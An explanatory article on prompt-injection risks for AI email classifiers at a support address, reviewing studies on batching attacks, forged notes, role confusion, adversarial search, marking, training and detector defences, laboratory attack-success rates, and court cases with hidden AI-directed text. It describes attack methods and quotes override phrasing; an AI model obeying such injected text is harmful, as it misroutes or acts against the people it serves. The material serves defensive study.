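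Almeida also writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that a model without text output can't invent a sentence, but it can still pick the wrong label, and a sender can still cause it to do so. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested 30 models of this type on 374 selected injections, and all 24 models that weren't used to select the attacks made errors.

Typed models are supposed to add probabilities that code can rely on. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 0.9, about 90 percent are right. The support company could then send everything below 0.9 to a clerk and know roughly how many errors remain. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested calibration at eBay on a related task, detecting prompt injections. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect. Jev's gap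 was 0.541, hardly better than the 0.571 of a small conventional classifier whose scores they had adjusted afterwards. Jev did slightly worse on one other measure and clearly worse on another. It may do better at sorting tickets, but a company can only find out by testing it on its own labelled mail.

Microsoft gives the same advice about its competing product, Microsoft-Decision-1, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026). Microsoft released the model in October 2026, after further training Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B to score fixed options in a single pass. Microsoft's Xbox researchers used it to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into set categories, almost the same task as the support company's. They found the results competitive with those of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, at a two-hundredth of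 the cost. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol*, Microsoft also reported that eight kinds of variation in the input changed the model's decision with an average probability of 1.3 percent. That figure measures stability under variation, not the rate of hijacking.

OpenAI, Cloudflare and Perplexity released similar products within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* reports that most of the newcomers are built on small existing models with added layers for input and output. A company that runs its own language model can get much the same behaviour by reading the probabilities of its labels directly. The property that matters for security is the short list of possible answers, whatever the brand.

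### How other messages get back in

Developers usually give a classifier memory by accident, when they add something useful to the input that also contains other people's messages. The s in the formula then depends on what strangers have written instead of staying fixed.

Batching is the clearest case. To save money, a program puts ten emails into one prompt after a single copy of the instructions and asks for ten numbered labels. In the formula, each label now depends on all ten messages. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, tested how far one hostile entry in a batch could affect the rest. They grouped 200 school maths problems and 200 reading questions into 80 batches of five. In each batch, they picked one question at random and added an instruction aimed at every answer in the batch. Some instructions asked for extra content, such as an advertisement or a link. Others interfered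 with the reasoning, for example by having the model alter each numerical result. They used 150 instructions, 100 of which applied to each type of question, for a total of 8,000 attacked batches.

The attacks worked on an average of 62.8 to 96.8 percent of the questions, depending on the model:

| Model | Success rate, no defence | With an instruction to treat questions independently | Same defence, attacker tries to override it |
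|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller sample) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

On the maths problems, the attacks on reasoning cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0 to 24.6 percent. Results were similar for batches of five and ten. The attacks worked best when the instruction was in the first question, and usually worked better with it at the end of the batch than in the middle. A stranger who writes to a support address can't choose where their message falls in the batch, but can send several copies.

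Yue and Yao also looked for the mechanism in the smaller Llama model by swapping internal values between paired runs. They found that a few attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, strongly affected whether an attack succeeded. These heads attended mostly to the injected instruction. Yue and Yao only had the computing power to check a small set of cases.

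The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since trained models harder against injection. The tasks also differ from labelling, where the answer is a single word from a list, so the percentages are weak evidence about a present-day classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly immune once it had a suitable instruction, which shows that a model can learn to keep the entries apart, but the results for the other six show that an operator shouldn't assume it. Yue and Yao suggest a detector that reads the model's internal values and reruns suspicious batches one question at a time. It judged 92 to 98 percent of batches correctly. A company that already runs every message separately doesn't need it.

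A closed label set doesn't make batching safe either. Each answer is still one of five labels, but in a batch of ten emails, one sender may influence all ten answers, nine of which are for other customers. If ten hostile emails a day land in ten different batches, 90 legitimate emails share an input with a hostile one.

Thread history has a smaller reach. If the program adds the earlier emails of a conversation, the model reads text that a customer sent in March again in April. In most threads the same person wrote both emails and can affect only their own labels, but when several people are copied, any of them can affect the others' labels. History also dilutes the input. According to techtrenches.dev's *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe itself lists among Jev's weak points that its answers drift as irrelevant state accumulates.

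Developers often add a few sample messages with their correct labels to the instructions, a technique known as few-shot prompting. These examples deserve more suspicion because past traffic is the obvious place to find them, and a stranger's email used as an example goes into every later call. Yue and Yao mention earlier work in which malicious content in the examples led models into wrong chains of reasoning. Staff can write the examples themselves or paraphrase real emails, and keep them under the same version number as the rest of the instructions.

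Retrieval does the same thing more selectively. The program searches old tickets or help pages for text similar to the new email and adds what it finds. An attacker can write a ticket full of the words customers use when they ask for refunds, and the search will fetch it whenever someone asks for one. Help pages that only staff can edit are much safer to search than tickets.

In a feedback loop, the classifier's own answers return as input. Suppose that each month the company picks the messages with the most confident labels and uses them as the next month's examples or as data for further training. These messages can include a hijacked email with a confident wrong label. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) found that confidence scores don't reliably stop hijacks, so high confidence is a poor filter here. The loop also works through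 people if clerks tend to accept the label they see and the company records their acceptance as a human judgement.

An operator can replay an old email to check whether anything besides the message and the instructions reached the model. The operator rebuilds the model's input from the stored email and the version number of the instructions, then compares it with the input that the program logged at the time. If the two differ by even one character, something else got in.

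### What the design costs

The serious drawback of this design is the loss of context. Short answers to earlier questions make no sense alone, and a third complaint about the same fault looks like the first. The classifier also can't detect that 400 similar emails have arrived that morning.

Ordinary code can restore some of the context lost by classifying each message separately. It can count near-identical emails without a model. It can also look up facts about the sender and add them to the input as short fields, such as the age of the account, the number of open tickets, or the type of the last question the company asked, taken from a fixed list of templates. The fields should hold only numbers and values from fixed lists, which leave an outsider little room to insert instructions. A company name or a delivery note is free text that a customer typed, so it can carry an injection as well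 as an email can.

The code should do the arithmetic too. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports a warning in Jev's documentation that the model can't count, compare dates or calculate. The program therefore works out that Ana's account is more than 30 days old and gives the model that fact instead of the date she opened the account.

Facts that decide whether something happens are better kept out of the model altogether. A sender can write a false account age into an email in the same format as the real field, and the model may use the false one. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes an example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and the application's code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the limit. The email's wording can't change what that code finds in the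 database.

Classifying each message in a separate call costs little. If each call has 800 tokens, including 300 of instructions, 10,000 messages a day use 8 million tokens. Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 both charge $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the bill is about $0.34 a day, or $123 a year. Batching ten messages per call would send the instructions 1,000 times instead of 10,000, saving 2.7 million tokens, or about $0.11 a day. Jevals reports a median time of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev, so a program that waited for each answer before sending the next message would finish the day's mail in about 77 minutes.

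Batching is more tempting with a large general model. If the 200 to 1 ratio from Microsoft's Xbox test held at the support address, the same mail would cost about $67 a day, and batching by ten could save up to $23 a day, or about $8,000 a year. Before batching, a company can try a smaller model on its own mail. Many providers also charge less for long instructions repeated across calls, so a company can get part of the saving and still keep each email in its own call.

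## What markers, training and detectors add

Giving each email its own call stops a sender from changing the labels on other people's emails, but senders can still get their own email put in the wrong queue. Developers can make this harder without rebuilding the pipeline. They can mark the message so that the model is more likely to distinguish it from the instructions, choose a model trained to resist injection, or have a second model screen each message first.

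### Marking the message

The simplest marker is a delimiter, a symbol or tag placed before and after the message. The instructions identify everything between the delimiters as outside text that the model must not obey. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) compared delimiters with two stronger markers on OpenAI models from 2023. They called this family of techniques spotlighting.

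Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents that each contained a command to answer with a particular keyword, and counted how often the model gave that keyword instead of doing its task. About 60 percent of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A warning in the instructions barely changed this rate, and delimiters halved it. Hines and colleagues still advise against delimiters, partly because an attacker who learns the symbols can put them in the message too.

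Datamarking replaces every space in the message with a chosen character, so that the customer's complaint becomes "The^export^button^has^failed", and the instructions explain that text joined in this way is data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cut the attacks' success rate from about 50 to 3.1 percent when the model summarised documents. The rate with datamarking was 8.0 percent when the model answered questions about them. The model did as well as before on four standard language tests. A Unicode private-use character makes a good marker because the handler can delete it from incoming mail without harming the text.

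Encoding rewrites the message in a code such as base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few signs that capable models can decode. The attacks' success rate fell to 0.0 percent for summaries and 1.8 percent for questions. But GPT-3.5 Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the strongest models. That rules it out for a company that wants a small, cheap classifier.

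The keyword attack is blunt and unrelated to the document around it. An instruction not to obey commands does nothing against the forged remark about billing, which contains no command. Google's experience with Gemini also raises doubts about why markers work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. Ablation tests showed that this helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. The markers would therefore probably do little against attacks in some languages, which matters for a support address with customers abroad.

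### Why role tags do not bind a model

Chat models have their own role tags, and Ye and colleagues measured how much these tags affect what happens inside four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes for each token, on the same passages of web text wrapped in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool output. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tags change those numbers.

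Ye and colleagues then put what users had typed in 200 real conversations inside the tags for tool output, where an email appears when an agent fetches it. Despite the tags, the probe gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and never gave "tool output" more than 20 percent. The model treats text that reads like a user's request almost the same as text with a user's tag. They call this role confusion.

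Plain statements about who wrote a passage have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues wrapped one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in 212 different framings. Framings that declared the text came from the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by the probe's "user" score. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent with these framings, the success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest "user" scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest.

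This correlation alone doesn't prove that the confusion causes the hijack, because wording that sounds like the user may be persuasive in other ways. A second experiment, on text that imitates a model's own written reasoning, provides stronger evidence. When another model rephrased the forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Ye and colleagues did not probe the much larger commercial models.

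The forged line about billing also makes a claim about who has spoken, because it attributes a decision to the support team. Ye and colleagues tested users, tools and reasoning rather than a support team's filing notes, but their results give no reason to expect that tags around the email would cancel the claim. They also found that the later text comes, the less it reads to the model like a system instruction, whatever its tags. This is a small argument for keeping a classifier's instructions short.

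### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Training can also teach a model to ignore instructions found in data. StruQ, an academic method, starts from a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Its developers reserved special tokens to mark the data and trained the model on clean and "dirty" examples, as Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) explain in *May I have your Attention?*. In clean examples the model carries out a legitimate instruction, and in dirty ones it learns to ignore a further instruction in the data. When the model is in use, a filter removes the special tokens from incoming text so that a sender cannot forge the boundary.

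*SecAlign* (2024), a later method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function. The data part says the function should determine whether a number is prime, and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer supplies the function, and the rejected one answers the question about dinosaurs. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A program can produce such pairs by joining strings, without anyone labelling them. In 90 percent of the attacked examples, the injected instruction follows the data, and the rest use a more elaborate disguise.

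According to Pandya and colleagues, OpenAI's training for its instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles, works on the same principles. StruQ and SecAlign both cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to nearly zero. Attackers who can read a model's weights have still got past these defences in up to 70 percent of cases. They can read the weights of a published open model, but not those of a model that a company rents.

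The content of the training pairs is a more awkward limit for the support classifier. The pairs teach a model to refuse a second task, such as answering a question about dinosaurs while writing code. The forged line instead supplies false evidence for the first task, so a model can follow its training perfectly and still answer "billing". Training a model to distrust such remarks would make it less accurate on honest messages, because honest customers also write that a colleague has told them to contact billing. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about agents: a model that learns to suspect every request to upload a file becomes less useful to users who want a file uploaded.

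### Success rates in the laboratories' own tests

Laboratories publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with most major releases, and several now give the success rates of prompt injections. These rates mean little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The figures below come from Anthropic's cards, as the press and a consultancy reported them.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
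|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
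| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 rows come from VentureBeat, and the two rows on adaptive attacks come from Digital Applied (2026). The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content worked more often than attacks typed directly into the chat, which rarely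 worked. An inbound email is outside content. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

The progress within a year is large. The first row also shows that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 percent. Some scenarios therefore seem to resist almost any number of attempts, while others give way quickly. An average over scenarios is a poor guide to one particular classifier, which may belong to either group.

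The support address does not limit an attacker to 15 attempts, although each attempt requires an email and the only feedback is which department replies. An attacker who guesses the model can practise on it elsewhere. The cards also measure whether a model performs acts it has good reason to refuse, such as leaking a file, and sending a message to the wrong queue is not such an act. A company therefore cannot assume that a model with a 2 percent rate on such a test will have the same rate when it labels messages.

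### A second model in front of the first

A detector reads each message before the main model does and returns a score for how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the code blocks the message or sends it to a person. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks, and others are general language models told to look for injections. A third design compares the main model's internal activations before and after it reads the message to see whether its task has shifted.

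A public contest that Microsoft and several partners ran between December 2024 and April 2025 tested all of these defences on email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a simulated assistant that answered a user's questions by reading a small mailbox. In each attempt, a participant wrote one email for the mailbox that was meant to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. To win, the email had to reach the model, get past the detector and trigger the mail tool with the right recipient and text. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt how far they had got, but they could not see the model's answer. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

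In the first phase, fewer than 1 percent of about 371,000 submissions achieved every goal. But teams could try as often as they liked, and the share of teams that eventually succeeded was much higher. The first column below covers the scenario in which the email also had to steal a figure from another message, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The other columns draw on all the scenarios and on later tests.

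| Defence | Teams that succeeded in the end | Average failed tries before a team's first success | Working attacks flagged in a later replay | False alarms on 1,000 ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given | does not flag | does not flag |
| Detector of shifts in internal numbers | 44.0% | 159 | 76–95% | 4.0–5.7% |
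| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | not given | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The number of tries varied widely around the averages, from a handful for some teams to thousands for others. About 19 percent of the submissions that a detector caught had got the model to use the mail tool, compared with 4 percent of those it missed. Disguising an attack evidently weakens it, so having a detector helps even against attacks that it misses.

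For the second phase, the organisers improved nearly every defence at once and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. No team then beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Participants had improved too. The trained text classifier flagged only 43 percent of the second phase's working attacks in its original version and 49 percent in its updated version. Because so much changed between the phases, the contest does not show which improvement mattered most.

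Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks, unchanged, against models that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 22.8 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 32 percent on a Meta model trained with SecAlign. On established benchmarks, which mostly reuse a few templates, attack success rates had been at most 0.2 percent for GPT-5 and below 5 percent for Meta's model. Attacks that people adapt to a defence usually succeed far more often than results on a fixed test set suggest, so a vendor's detection rate on such a set is best read as an upper limit.

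### A thousand honest emails for each hostile one

False alarms are the greater problem at the support address, because nearly all of its mail is honest. Suppose that 10 of the day's 10,000 messages carry an injection, so that the share of hostile mail, π, is 0.001. If a detector flags a fraction r of the hostile messages and a fraction f of the honest ones, then

share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

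The language model that acted as judge had r = 0.994 and f = 0.05. It would catch nearly all ten hostile messages but also stop about 500 honest ones, so only 2 percent of its alarms would be real. All the detectors together would raise about 1,000 false alarms that day, and 1 percent of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, one-fiftieth of the judge's rate.

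The trained text classifier looks better on false alarms, with none in 1,000 emails. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent would get the same result about one time in twenty, and at 10,000 emails a day it would block 30 honest customers daily. The classifier also misses a third or more of the attacks.

The 1,000 emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, whose staff constantly asked one another to send a report or forward a file. Customers make similar requests, asking the company to disregard an earlier message, mark a ticket as urgent or pass a complaint to the accounts department. A customer who reports a fraudulent email pastes in somebody else's commands, and a software company's customers may paste in prompts of their own. A detector that looks for wording will flag these messages, and after a few weeks of false alarms clerks learn to dismiss them.

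Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest looking at context instead, such as whom an instruction addresses and whether the proposed action fits what the user asked for. That may work for an assistant with a mail tool. But a classifier only chooses a label, and "billing" is a normal choice even when an injected instruction caused it, so comparing the action with the request would not expose the injection.

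### Hidden text in two courts

Two court cases in 2026 show what screening contributes in practice. In Connecticut, a self-represented plaintiff put tiny white text on the white pages of his motion, telling any AI that read it to produce output in his favour. The state's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. On 6 August the judge withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, holding that the attempt was improper even though it deceived nobody, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems.

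Three months earlier, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, had received a petition with a similar white passage instructing any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Brazilian labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to help staff analyse filings and draft decisions. According to the court system's own statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and kept the text from being processed. The judge examined the passage himself before acting on it. He fined the two lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about 84,000 reais, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. They denied trying to manipulate the court and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

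The hidden text failed in Connecticut because there was no model for it to act on, and in Brazil because a check came before the model. Nobody knows how Galileu's model would have answered without the check. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that the news site 404 Media gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against the plaintiff. When asked, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and a model's account of its own reasons is even less reliable.

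Hidden text is also an unusually good target for a detector in legal filings. Lawyers have hardly any honest reason to put white sentences on a white page, so a detector would raise few of the false alarms that would swamp a support address. Hidden text is a weaker clue in email, where newsletters use it routinely, and it is no help against an injection in plain sight. The press reports only the cases somebody caught, and those cases have not deterred others. In November 2026, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine for a hidden command aimed at AI in Brazil's Supreme Court.

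### What the measures are worth for a label

If an injected email can change only which queue it goes to, a clerk can undo the damage in about a minute. Ten successful hijacks a day would then take about ten minutes to fix, and the company should weigh each measure against that time.

Markers such as delimiters or datamarking take only a few lines of code, and the company can check on its own labelled mail whether the classifier still sorts as well as before. Markers should stop some of the blunt commands but will do little about false evidence, so relaxing any other control because of them would be a mistake.

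Resistance to injection comes with the choice of model and costs nothing extra if the model is otherwise suitable. It is useful mainly against senders who directly tell the classifier what to answer. The small typed models that suit this job best are not in the table of Anthropic's results, so the company would have to measure their resistance itself.

Using a detector to block mail isn't worthwhile here. At a minute per alarm, the judge from the email contest would take up more than eight hours of the clerks' time a day to prevent ten minutes of re-sorting, and it would delay 500 customers. The company could instead record a detector's scores without blocking any messages. A sudden rise in scores would then reveal a campaign, and clerks could read a small sample of the flagged messages. A low confidence score from the classifier is another possible, though unreliable, reason for a second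 look.

The support agent that drafts replies reads the same emails as the classifier and can also act on them, so an injection that does no real harm by changing a label may matter a great deal when the agent reads it. If the agent can do something that a clerk cannot undo, it could be worth holding a few hundred emails a day for a person to review before the agent sees them.

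## Measuring how often injected text changes the label

Published hijack rates for classifiers range from zero to more than 90 percent, sometimes for the same model, so the support company has to measure its own. The rate's denominator should include only eligible calls, which are attacked calls where the clean message gets a label other than the one the attacker wants. For example, if a customer's message is about a bill and would be labeled "billing" anyway, adding injected text to get that label can't count as a hijack.

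### Five systems sorting news articles

Yao and colleagues ran a test that resembles the support company's task. Five systems each classified 200 news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each article, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random as the attacker's target and wrote five kinds of text naming it: a command to disregard the question, a forged note from the editors, a ready-made answer in a format that programs use, a hashtag, and a notice that the call was only a test. They tried each text before the article, after it and in a separate notes field. Each system therefore received 3,000 attacked calls, 15 per article, and 200 clean ones.

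The injected texts hijacked between 15 and 54 percent of the eligible calls. Two general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, had the lowest rates. The researchers used them as classifiers by reading the probabilities of four answer letters. OpenAI's typed decision model, gpt-6-luna, had the next lowest rate, at 24 percent. The rate was 30 percent for an older type of classifier, which scores whether a statement follows from a text, and 54 percent for open-bosun, a small typed model.

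None of the prompts told the model to ignore instructions inside the article, so these rates apply to classifiers without the simplest defence. Such warnings have greatly helped some models and barely helped others, so it is unclear how much one would have lowered the rates here.

### Ranking hijacks is easier than stopping them

The company doesn't know which label an attacker wants, but it receives a probability with every label. Yao and colleagues asked whether a low top probability indicates a hijack. They evaluated this in two ways and reached very different conclusions.

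The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hijack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean answer, which here means that its top probability is lower. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means that every hijack ranks as more suspicious than every clean answer. Software has to act on one message at a time, so it needs a threshold, a top probability below which it sends the message to a clerk. The operator usually sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms the clerks can handle.

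Top probability can have a high AUROC as a hijack detector and still catch no hijacks at a false-alarm rate the clerks can accept. Suppose the classifier labels 100 honest emails, 88 with a top probability above 0.95 and 12 with one between 0.40 and 0.78. Every hijack has a top probability of 0.80. A hijack is then less confident than 88 of the 100 honest answers, so the AUROC is 0.88. But if the clerks can accept only 5 false alarms per 100 emails, the threshold has to fall among the 12 unsure answers, below 0.80, and every hijack passes. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would catch all the hijacks but cause 12 false alarms per 100 emails, or 1,200 a day at the support address.

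Yao and colleagues found much the same pattern. They used 100 separate clean articles to set each threshold so that at most 5 percent of clean answers would raise an alarm, then tested it on 200 new articles with the forged editors' note placed after the text.

| System | Correct on clean articles | Hijack rate, all 15 versions | AUROC of low confidence | Forged-note hijacks missed by the threshold |
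|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 88% | 15% | 0.87 | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 18% | 0.86 | 70% |
| gpt-6-luna | 84% | 24% | 0.90 | 67% |
| Older classifier | 90% | 30% | 0.90 | 87% |
| open-bosun | 78% | 54% | 0.55 | 97% |

Low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from clean ones well on four systems. On open-bosun it did hardly better than chance, because the hijacked answers were about as confident as the clean ones. On the three models that run on a provider's servers, the threshold fell at a top probability of 0.62 to 0.70, and it missed many hijacks that were more confident than that. The estimated shares of missed hijacks are rough because, with only 100 articles, a threshold depends on the handful of least confident answers. The 95 percent intervals for these three models run from 21 to 100 percent.

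When the note also stated that its label was certain, it hijacked at least 99 percent of eligible calls on the same three models, and the threshold missed at least 99 percent of those hijacks. Asking a second model, or rewording the question to the same model, produced the same wrong label nearly every time.

A classifier can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, and still be confidently wrong about injected messages, because calibration is an average over many messages. Suppose it gives 1,000 honest emails a probability of 0.9 and gets 900 of them right, which is perfect calibration. It then gives 50 injected emails the wrong label, also at 0.9. Accuracy at that level drops only from 90 to 86 percent, even though the probability is useless for all 50 injected emails. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated,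 but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models that had to pick the better of two answers, and found that better calibration was not associated with less bias from irrelevant cues.

### One decision model choosing between tools

Wu and Lim (2026) found much lower rates in *Decision Hijacking*, which tested Jev, the typed decision model described earlier. They rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 situations. Each case stops just after an agent has fetched a piece of text, when it has to choose its next step. Jev received the user's request, the steps taken so far and the fetched text, then chose whether to finish the task, use the same tool again, or use the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker could write in only one slot of the fetched text.

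The attacker's option was chosen in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8 percent. The injected text raised that option's probability by 0.043 on average, usually far too little to change the choice. When the text also included the familiar demand to ignore all earlier instructions, which strengthens attacks on some text-writing agents, the attacker's option was never chosen.

Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities. For each case, a program tried 24 more variants and kept any that raised the probability of the attacker's option by at least 0.01. The highest probability found rose to 0.084 on average. The attacker's option won in 18 cases, or 3.5 percent, where a win meant that Jev chose it in at least three of five fresh calls. In one case, Jev chose it in all five calls with the text saved after 16 variants, but in only two with the text saved after 24.

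Fourteen of the 18 successful attacks had the same goal, which concerned sending out emergency services. Without that goal, attacks succeeded in 4 of 493 cases, or 0.8 percent. The search also covered only 72 combinations, because the program could only combine a few fixed beginnings and endings and repeat the text.

### Why the rates differ so much

The two studies injected different kinds of text. A genuine note from the editors would be good evidence of a news article's topic, so the forged note supports one of the answers the classifier was already considering. In the tool cases, the injected text asks for something the user never requested, such as a payment, and the user's actual request in the same input contradicts it. Yao and colleagues later compared the two kinds of text on one task. A command insisting on the target label hijacked 2 percent of eligible calls on gpt-6-luna, 4 percent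 on Kimi-K3 and 14 percent on Qwen3.8-Flash. The forged note hijacked 50, 21 and 16 percent, respectively.

The share of the input that the attacker controls also matters. Wu and Lim sorted their 510 cases by this share and by the starting margin, or how far the correct option led the attacker's option before any search. The table shows how often the attacker's option won after 24 more variants.

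| Starting margin | Injected text inside a longer record | Injected text is most of the record |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

Wu and Lim looked for these patterns after the experiment, and two of the groups are tiny, so the table is only a lead to follow up. The patterns are still worrying for a support address, where the sender writes the whole message and no trusted request accompanies it.

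Other tests give better evidence that the starting margin matters. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues reversed about 30 percent of the verdicts a model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had three such models shop in a simulated grocery store, choosing between two products at a time. Without any cue, the models bought the target product 47 to 49 percent of the time, so the margin was close to zero. A label claiming the highest customer satisfaction raised this to between 75 and 96 percent, and preselecting the product raised it to at least 97.5 percent.

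The three server-run news classifiers were nearly certain of most clean articles, so their margins were wide, but injected text still moved 15 to 24 percent of eligible calls to the attacker's topic. The margin helps predict which messages injected text will relabel in a given system, but it does not explain the gap between the two studies.

The task also affects how often some systems are hijacked. Yao and colleagues repeated their test on two more sets of 200 texts, with 1,800 attacked calls each. One set contained encyclopedia entries about companies, athletes, animals and films, which are easy to tell apart. The other contained questions from categories that people confuse, such as health and family. Kimi-K3 was hijacked 36 times on the easy set and 337 times on the hard one, while gpt-6-luna was hijacked 739 and 801 times. The injected texts differed between the sets, so the comparison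 is loose, but a company whose labels overlap should expect results closer to those on the hard set.

Finally, the attacker's effort can affect the results more than any other factor. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the same version of Jev as Wu and Lim, using 862 questions from fields such as support triage and content moderation. Another language model proposed edits and improved them using Jev's answers, with up to about 100 queries per question in most methods. The attacks reversed 46.3 percent of the decisions that Jev had got right. Resending identical requests produced a wrong answer only 0.17 percent of the time, so chance explains almost none of the reversals. On a smaller sample, the first proposed edit reversed 13.1 percent of decisions, and the full search reversed 43.2 percent.

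The effect of attacker effort is even clearer in *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026). Common fixed injections, including direct commands and a forged copy of Jev's answer format, changed no correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. An automated search that used Jev's probabilities succeeded on 58 of 180 targets. Some of the texts it found also worked on documents not used in the search, so an attacker could run the search elsewhere and send the support address a single email.

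### Cues that are not commands

False evidence can change a label almost as often as a direct command. Hu and colleagues found that, after a full search, direct commands reversed 92.0 percent of Jev's correct decisions, plausible but faulty arguments for the wrong answer reversed 77.2 percent, and a third party's stated opinion reversed 57.5 percent. When they removed every argument that contained a typical command word, the remaining arguments reversed 77.6 percent.

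In one of their cases, which could have come from the support company, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can create in a day. The question belongs under card limits. Rewording it and reordering the options left Jev's answer unchanged, with a confidence of 1.00. Adding an argument that the question was really about the account balance changed the answer to "balance", with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97.

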